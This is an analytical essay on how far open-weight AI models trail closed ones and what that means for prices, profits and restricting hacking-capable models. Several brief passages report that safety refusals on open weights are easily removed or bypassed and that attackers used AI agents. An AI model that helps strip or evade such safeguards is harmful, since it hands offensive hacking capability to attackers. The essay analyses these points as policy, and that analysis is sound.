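An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step, and the developer charges a lower rate for the part the model has already processed. Suppose each model reads 100,000 new tokens and writes 20,000. V4 Pro costs 24 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 17 cents. Adding two million tokens of repeated history raises the cost to 27 cents for V4 Pro and 32 cents for GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro therefore costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for a single long document but less for a long agent session, even if both models use the same number of tokens.

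DeepSeek seems to have cut its prices soon after CAISI's test. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at $1.19, or about 1.2 cents per million tokens, which is below the lowest rate in CAISI's table. Prices can also rise. Moonshot raised its output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens with Kimi K3, then cut it to $10. At $15, K3 cost $0.95 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, almost as much as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04) and twice as much as GLM-5.2.

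The newest capabilities are getting more expensive to use, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. Xataka notes that subscribers feel their credits run out faster with each new model, which can happen even while the price of any fixed level of performance falls.

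Newer models also take on longer tasks, which cost more to hire a person for. Redwood Research used METR's data to compare the cost of running a model with the cost of paying a human for the same task. For tasks of the length each model could complete half the time, the ratio of AI cost to human cost has not risen across successive frontier models. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task models can handle doubled about every three months. A new capability can therefore be cheap compared with human labour from the start, even if it costs much more than using last year's model.

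### What runs on one graphics card

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. In the usual format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes. Compressing each weight to four bits reduces this to 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card with some room left for the text being processed. A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the weights.

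In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. In July 2025 LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, one point less than OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 87%.

Epoch AI warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks, since developers are more likely to train small models towards particular benchmarks. It also suggested that heavily distilled models are more brittle and that, below some size, a model may never be a good general agent. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 supports part of this, because the smaller models distilled from R1 kept much more of its skill at mathematics than of its scientific knowledge.

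Newer evidence is weaker. In May 2026 the blog Intelligibberish (2026) recommended Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B for coding on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and gave its SWE-Bench score as 77.2%. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI had measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many weights. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CAISI's scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers'. Still, similar results from models so different in size suggest that the test no longer separates them well. Intelligibberish also reports that another Qwen model, which has 35 billion weights but uses only 3 billion at a time, writes 100 to 120 tokens a second on an RTX 4090.

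Mozilla's figures for September 2026 show a larger gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6 and the best that fits on one GPU scored 40, according to Tom's Hardware. They trailed the top closed model by 10 and 23 points, while the best open model of any size trailed it by three. The limit of a single GPU therefore accounted for 20 of the 23 points.

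GPT-5.4 scored at least 51 points on a nearly identical version of the index in March 2026, so closed models gained at most about 12 points in the six months to September. If they had always improved at that pace, they would have passed 40 points about a year before that September. This rough one-year lag is at the long end of Epoch AI's range for gaming cards. But Mozilla's single GPU may be a data-centre chip with much more memory, in which case the lag for a home user is longer.

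### Downloadable does not mean usable by anyone

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even in a four-bit format, according to Tom's Hardware, enough to fill the memory of 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres, for running K3. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight Nvidia GB300 GPUs, and several connected machines for a service with many users.

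*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that ordinary open-source software runs on almost any computer, but running a large model for many users takes coordinating software and someone to manage the costs, as well as constant access to GPUs. Researchers can sometimes get funding to train models but seldom to run them. As a result, many people who are free to download a model have no way to use it themselves.

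Most of them can pay a hosting company instead, but the host sees the customer's text and can refuse requests or stop offering the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) predicted that frontier capabilities would become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The forecast is reasonable for capabilities that can run on a gaming card. K3's capabilities are widely available through hosts, but using them free of a host's rules requires a cluster of data-centre chips.

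The lag that applies to a user therefore depends on where the model has to run. A hospital that can send patient records to a trusted host can use K3. If it must keep the records on a single server of its own, it has to choose a model about seven points lower on Mozilla's chart, regardless of K3's licence.

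## What the lag does to prices and profits

Developers of frontier models spend billions of dollars on a new model before it earns anything, and a short lag may leave them too little time to earn the money back. If rivals soon match each new model at a lower price and buyers switch, the leader has to cut its own price until it barely covers the cost of running the model, and it never recovers what it spent on development. Anthropic acknowledges part of this risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warning that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

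### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model. The model then brings in $600 million a month more than it costs to run, until a cheaper open-weight model matches it and that premium disappears the same day. These numbers are hypothetical.

With a lag of eight months, the company earns $4.8 billion and makes a profit of $1.8 billion. With a lag of four months, it earns $2.4 billion but loses $600 million overall. It breaks even at five months, which is within the range of estimates for the real lag in 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

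| Assumption | Result with a four-month lag | Result with an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Premium ends when a rival catches up | −$0.6 billion | +$1.8 billion |
| Premium takes four months to build up evenly to $600 million | −$1.8 billion | +$0.6 billion |
| Half the premium lasts for another six months | +$1.2 billion | +$3.6 billion |
| Premium is twice as large | +$1.8 billion | +$6.6 billion |

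A frontier developer that keeps half its price premium for six months after a rival catches up gains as much as it would from three more months of lag. Doubling the premium makes a four-month lag as profitable as an eight-month lag at the original premium. Profits therefore depend on buyers' loyalty and how much they will pay to be a few months ahead, as well as on the length of the lag.

The example also treats each model as a separate business, but leading companies usually replace a model before open ones match it. Anthropic says that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers of its older models may have left for rivals, or they may have moved to a newer Claude. If they moved to a newer Claude, Anthropic keeps its premium, but only while it keeps paying to develop new models.

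### The nearest rival may be another closed model

Rivals do catch up within months, at least on benchmarks. A leader faces even more pressure than the argument implies, because another closed model can end its lead before an open one does. TechCentral.ie notes that no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' and partly to OpenAI's strong Astra model. If that is right, Anthropic's growth would have slowed even if open models had trailed the frontier by a year.

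### Tokens move faster than money

Eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were open-weight in August 2026, by Mozilla's count. Between May and September 2025, however, closed models took about 96% of the revenue. The market changed a good deal between those dates, but the larger difference is that the first figure measures tokens and the second measures dollars. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), with data up to 9 September, two of the top ten entries were free versions.

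In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined OpenRouter's daily token counts with its prices and benchmark scores. Open models processed 21% of the tokens but earned 4% of the revenue, because they cost about a sixth as much as closed models. They scored about 90% as high on GPQA. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while those of DeepSeek, the top-earning open developer, brought in $76,000.

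Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which users paid for a closed model although a cheaper open one scored higher. Switching to the open model in all these cases would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimate that users would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. The figure ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, depending on how they estimate the market's size and match the models.

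Buyers probably weren't wasting this much money. The calculation compares models only on benchmark scores and price per token, so if buyers pay more for a closed model because of its other qualities, the extra counts as a lost saving. Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and treat the sum as a measure of how much those other qualities matter. They also extrapolate from OpenRouter data covering less than 1% of the market, and closed models probably had an even larger share among buyers who were less inclined to switch than OpenRouter's users.

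Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many models, has published more recent data. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives tokens and spending for the same months.

| Platform and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
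| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight, so the true open-weight shares are somewhat higher. Judging by these shares, the other models cost about six times as much per token in July, the same ratio as on OpenRouter a year earlier. The open-weight share of tokens then jumped again, to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent through Vercel that month.

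Buyers do switch models, but mostly for work where they were already using cheap ones. Between April and July, Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from almost 40% to 11%, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has nearly halved its AI spending by steering employees towards cheaper models such as Kimi and GLM, and Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*.

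### How far prices fall

When Nagle and Yue collected their data, 16 companies were competing to sell DeepSeek V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Closed developers have still cut prices. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

The average price can also fall because buyers switch models. On Vercel, the average price per token fell 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed flat if customers had used the same mix of models as in June. Switching hurts a company that loses customers, but it does not force down the price its remaining customers pay.

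Open-weight developers are also trying to charge more than their models cost to run. Z.ai raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and API use still grew by 400%, according to Exame's *Na guerra da IA chinesa, Z.AI paga o preço da corrida* (2026). Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30% of what they earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*. If hosts pass on such a fee, the price of the best open models will stay well above the cost of running them, which would give closed developers more room to charge above cost too.

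The investor Tunguz found in July that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Frontier companies therefore face much stronger price competition for simple work than for difficult work.

### Who is covering their costs

The table compares three developers' operating results, which include the costs of both developing new models and running existing ones. Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, OpenAI's from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and Z.ai's from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

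| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Result as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | second quarter | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | +8% |
| Anthropic | third quarter | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | second quarter | $6.7 billion | −$12.3 billion | −184% |
| Z.ai | first half | 0.95 billion yuan | −2.15 billion yuan | −225% |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.29 billion for the third quarter, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. That charge grows with the company's value, so it is weak evidence of whether selling models is profitable.

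Anthropic roughly broke even on an operating basis over the two quarters while paying for its next models. This is strong evidence against the claim that a lag of a few months makes it impossible to recover development costs. OpenAI faced the same open-weight competitors and lost $1.84 for every dollar of revenue. The lag was the same for both companies, so the difference must come from something else, such as how much each spends or what its customers will pay for.

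Anthropic's position is less secure than these results suggest, because it has committed to spend $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing, and a rival could erode its premium much faster than Anthropic could get out of these contracts.

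Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if use keeps growing at its current pace. But AI companies' profits could still disappear, because the same spending would buy ten times as many tokens, which would cost more to produce.

The followers are in a weaker position. Z.ai spent 2.2 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. Its API business had a gross margin of 24.6%, so running costs took about three-quarters of what customers paid. That margin had been slightly negative a year earlier. Z.ai's gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan, less than a third of the increase in its research spending.

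Z.ai is growing so quickly that these results are already out of date. In August it put its annualised API revenue (one month's sales multiplied by 12) at $1.6 billion. That implies sales of about 900 million yuan that month, almost as much as in the first half of the year. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expect Z.ai to make an adjusted profit by 2028, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*.

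Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, after it released Kimi K3, and it hopes to reach $2 billion by the end of the year. A strong new model can evidently raise revenue quickly for an open-weight developer too. But Moonshot and Z.ai, like the leaders, risk having their models replaced by another open model within weeks. If short leads made it impossible to recover development costs, these companies would run out of money first, and the leaders would then face less competition.

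### How investors have reacted

Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. AI stocks soon recovered, as Cloutier and colleagues note. Nvidia sells chips, and its investors worried that good models might need fewer of them. The fall therefore doesn't show that cheap models threaten the profits of the companies that train frontier models, though people often cite it as evidence of that. Cheap models could ruin those companies and still increase demand for chips, if people used AI much more.

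Kimi K3 set off another sell-off in technology shares in July 2026, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Open-weight developers' shares also react to competitors. Z.ai's shares fell 7.7% in one day after a round of launches by Chinese rivals. The company had listed in Hong Kong in January at HK$116.20 a share. The price peaked at HK$2,980 in June and had fallen to HK$1,195 by the end of August.

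Anthropic's listing on 19 November shows more directly what investors expect from a frontier developer. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it has yet to issue. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In early October there had been talk of a $2 trillion valuation. The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

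Two weeks earlier Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so investors knew how close the open models were. They still valued Anthropic at a price that makes sense only if it eventually earns very large profits. Investors also valued Moonshot highly, at about $50 billion, or 50 times its annualised revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Investors may be wrong, and much of both valuations depends on growth in the whole market.

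### Why a few months' lead is worth paying for

The main reason is that a model costs little compared with the people who use it. Lambert writes in Interconnects that he would pay $2,000 a month for today's coding agents. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $15,000 a month. If the best agent makes the programmer 15% more productive than a free one would, it is worth $2,250 a month more. That holds even if an equally good free agent will arrive in half a year, because the employer can switch then.

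The best model's advantage is also larger in use than its scores suggest. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, and that this matters most to people who keep giving a model new kinds of problems. Someone who uses a model for the same small job thousands of times can test a cheap one on that job and ignore how well it does others.

Switching costs explain little of Anthropic's 65% share of spending on Vercel in July, because customers there can change models with one line of code. Leaving is harder for a company that has built its work around a supplier's products. In the third quarter, more than half of the customers that had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the past year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst note from the data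 company PitchBook, expects leads on benchmarks to fade within 6 to 12 months but advantages from integration, compliance and switching costs to last longer.

Trust in the supplier also matters, especially when the alternative is a Chinese company's own service. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly sending some users' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as its own, NDTV Profit reported. Moonshot had not publicly responded at the time. If the accusation is true, those users' text went to a company they had not chosen. A buyer can avoid this risk by running the weights itself or using another host. Closed suppliers can be unreliable too. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for three weeks in June.

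Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributes. Nagle and Yue discuss several of them but could not separate their effects using data on tokens, prices and benchmark scores.

### Perpetual catch-up or good enough

In February 2026 Lambert described open models as perpetually catching up. They keep improving, but closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the most profitable work is always slightly beyond what open models can do. He thought the most likely outcome by far was that the best open models would stay six to nine months behind.

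He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to join a small group of very profitable companies, each worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion within five to ten years. They may at first keep their best models off the API, to make them harder to distil and to save capacity for more profitable uses. Open models would take over repetitive work at prices close to running cost. He thinks this business will eventually be larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but many companies will share the revenue.

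The opposing view is that for most tasks, improvement beyond a certain level of performance is worth little. Once an open model can sort customer complaints accurately, buyers have no reason to pay more for a better one. As more tasks reach that level, the leaders can charge a premium for fewer of them. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that developers are already moving easier tasks to cheap open models, and that usage of Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August 2026. OpenRouter charges about 5% of what users spend, and its income per token has fallen by about 60% as they have moved to cheaper models.

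Both sides agree that buyers choose on price once a task is easy enough for cheaper models. They disagree about whether new, harder tasks will appear quickly enough to replace the ones the leaders lose. This depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag. If the frontier moves twice as fast, a four-month lead covers as many new tasks as an eight-month lead did before. If the frontier slows because most valuable tasks are already within reach, the premium leaders can charge shrinks even if the lag in months stays the same.

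Both views predict that open models will process a growing share of tokens, so that trend can't show which view is right. If Lambert is right, the leaders will keep most of the spending, and each new frontier model will launch at a high price. If open models become good enough for most work, their share of spending will rise with their share of tokens, and new frontier models will bring in less extra revenue than their predecessors did.

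So far the spending data favour Lambert. Anthropic has taken more than 60% of spending on Vercel in every month measured, even as the open-weight share of tokens more than tripled between April and July. Vercel also reports that Anthropic's average price rose in July from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of all other developers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because customers were moving to DeepSeek's very cheap models at the time, which lowered the other developers' average.

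The best evidence for the other side is that open models' share of spending more than doubled in July, after staying below 4% since April. Almost all the growth came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and are used for long agent tasks. Vercel considers them the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do. Coding is the most important market to watch, because it is the largest use on Vercel and Anthropic earns most of the coding revenue there. If programmers begin to settle for open models, the leaders will lose some of their most profitable customers, even if their models remain several months ahead.

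## What restricting access to the leading models achieves

A few months' lead is useful to defenders as well as to shareholders. While only closed models can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-protected software, their developers can lend them to the people who repair that software before attackers have anything as good. AISI calls this interval *preparation time*. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to create some, and the argument for doing so rests on five claims:

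- The capability would cause serious harm in the wrong hands.
- Restricting access delays that harm.
- The delay is long enough for defenders to finish a particular task.
- The defenders who have to do the task can use the model, and do.
- The restriction costs less than it gains.

The argument needs all five. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, for instance, a six-month restriction only moves the harm back six months.

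The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in 2023. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Later that month more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell both the models and the defences, but the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already given the same timescale in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies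 Warn*.

### Where the argument comes from

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, argued that restricting access to some capabilities would probably become more necessary as AI improved. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Anderljung co-wrote, points out that restriction gets harder as more companies learn to build advanced models, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends also working on *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For an attack on a hospital's computers, that could mean laws that deter the attacker, up-to-date software and good backups.

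In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. She means a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still build defences.

Toner was answering people who want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. A rule about the most capable models only has to cover the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, while a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people every year because that ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains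 traces of uranium.

In her view, holding back dangerous capabilities for a limited time would lengthen the buffer, and so would forecasting them sooner, because she counts the buffer from a clear forecast rather than from a model's release. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The lag limits how long defenders can use a restricted model before attackers have its equal, but work that does not need the model can start much earlier.

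### What ends the preparation time

Preparation time ends as soon as someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability, someone steals the restricted model's weights, or another developer releases an equally capable model. The open-weight lag alone therefore overstates the time available. Suppose that, within six months, an open-weight equivalent has a 50% chance of appearing, and theft and a rival's release each have a 20% chance of happening. If the three are independent, the chance that the preparation time lasts six months is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%.

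An open-weight release is the hardest of these events to reverse, because the developer can no longer monitor users or cut them off. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the weights can often undo easily, according to AISI. Some developers build in few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques usually bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards but never those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but AISI also says that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models.

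A rival's closed model only partly ends the preparation time, because its developer can still watch for misuse and cut off attackers. How much time remains depends on how well those safeguards work.

Theft is the hardest of the three to put a date on, because the developer may not notice it. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). A company at that level can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, so criminals would still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. A defence ministry could therefore have no time to prepare for attacks by that state, even if banks had months to prepare for attacks by criminals.

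### Weeks for a browser, years for encryption

AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in mid-2026. Whether that gives defenders enough time depends on the task. Delivering a finished fix to browser users is quick. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*), so 17 to 30 updates fit into the lag.

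Replacing the world's encryption takes much longer. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. *Post-quantum cryptography* relies on different problems, and governments want organisations to switch to it before such a computer exists.

| Defensive task | Time allowed, counted from December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome: deliver the next batch of fixes | about a week |
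| Anthropic and OpenAI: move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | up to seven months |
| US federal government: complete the move | three to four years (deadline 2030) |
| Large organisations in the UK: have a plan ready | one to two years (by 2028) |
| Large organisations in the UK: complete the move | eight to nine years (by 2035) |

Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* gives the American deadline and says an executive order brought it forward from 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the British dates. British organisations could wait several times the length of the lag before their plans were due.

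Some organisations could finish before these deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch several years from now but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. But they are rich, young companies that run mostly on software they can change, while a government also has old equipment. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some of the software built into devices is difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

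A further problem with encryption is that, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If an organisation needs *m* years to switch to new encryption and its messages must stay secret for *s* years, the last message it sends under the old encryption has to remain unreadable for *m* + *s* years from now. With four years to switch and ten years of secrecy, that is 14 years, so an extra seven months makes little difference. By contrast, each software fix protects users from the time it reaches them, so even a short delay is worth having.

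#### No lag and an endless one

If open models had no lag at all, restricting a closed model would achieve nothing, because attackers could download an equally capable open model the same day. The lag could disappear without a new model if, as Toner mentions, someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have to rely on whatever they had already prepared based on a forecast.

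A permanent lag would leave little need to prepare against people without access to the leading models, but it would be hard to maintain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were only partly enforceable, and only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Nothing comparable stops people from copying a file of weights. A permanent restriction would also make its drawbacks permanent, including the advantage it gives to whoever holds the restricted models.

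Between these extremes, another month is very valuable if it lets defenders finish an important repair, but adds little once they have finished.

### Mythos Preview from April to August

The launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase, several security companies and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In explaining the restriction, Anthropic predicted that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely.

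Mozilla provides the best public evidence that defenders used the time. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to more capable models and partly to its engineers' better methods of steering them and filtering out false alarms.

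The total for the whole project, more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, is harder to interpret because it counts flaws found, and someone still has to write each fix and users have to install it. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI has made finding and fixing flaws feasible and that deploying the fixes is now the hard part. Mozilla ordinarily keeps the details of a bug private for several months after shipping the fix, because some users are slow to update. Ament and colleagues found in October that an open-weight model could build working attacks from fixes that a developer had published but not yet delivered, so publishing a fix can put users at risk until they install it.

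How long the partners' head start lasted depends on which later model counts as Mythos Preview's equal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, a closed model with safeguards | 16 |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which matches the older Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking | 70 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
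| Late August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | about 143 |

GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within 16 days, scoring three points lower on Epoch AI's cyber index. But OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users, so attackers could not use it freely.

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the two models' totals of successful exploits differed by only six in 410 attempts each, which could easily be chance. GLM-5.3 is still five points behind on Epoch AI's broader index, so Mythos Preview may keep an advantage at other kinds of hacking. For building exploits, however, restricting access allowed a little under five months to prepare.

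Not all of that time was due to Anthropic's restriction. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, with safeguards, Z.ai would probably have released GLM-5.3 about when it did, or somewhat sooner if it had been able to train on Mythos Preview's answers. Many more defenders would also have had Mythos Preview from the first day. But for almost five months, the restriction kept attackers from trying to get around the safeguards of the best hacking model available. Nobody has measured how many attacks that prevented.

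Z.ai also restricted access at first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. That is enough time to fix a few browser bugs and release the patches. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their best models for cybersecurity work.

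OpenAI followed Anthropic's example in September. It announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two months later, the model still trailed Astra at building exploits, scoring 75% to Astra's 100% in Moonshot's own results.

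### Keeping a discovery secret

In July Anthropic had no need to keep its discoveries secret, because they did not affect any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other makes new progress against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because people are choosing new encryption methods anyway and would rather learn of their flaws now.

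In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies have told the US government about the weaknesses, have restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

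Unlike restricting a model, keeping a discovery secret doesn't reduce the companies' sales, because no customer needs the discovery. But a discovery can leak in a conversation, and whoever learns it no longer needs the model that made it. Defenders also have to act on it in public. The NSA's advisory of 2 December revealed that AI companies had found something, and the next day Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a common encryption standard, according to a timeline by Zvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Whether or not that move was connected to the discoveries, attackers can study such announcements for clues about where to look.

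The NSA also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed by Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, objects to slowing such research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but argues that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them too.

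The companies' own experience supports Goldwasser's argument, since two competitors found weaknesses separately within a few months, and a third could do the same. It is probably true that both companies have stronger models than anyone else and that the discovery would come later if they stopped looking, but defenders would also lose their warning. Replacing encryption takes a long time, and finding a weakness early and keeping it quiet gives defenders more time to do it than not looking. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it.

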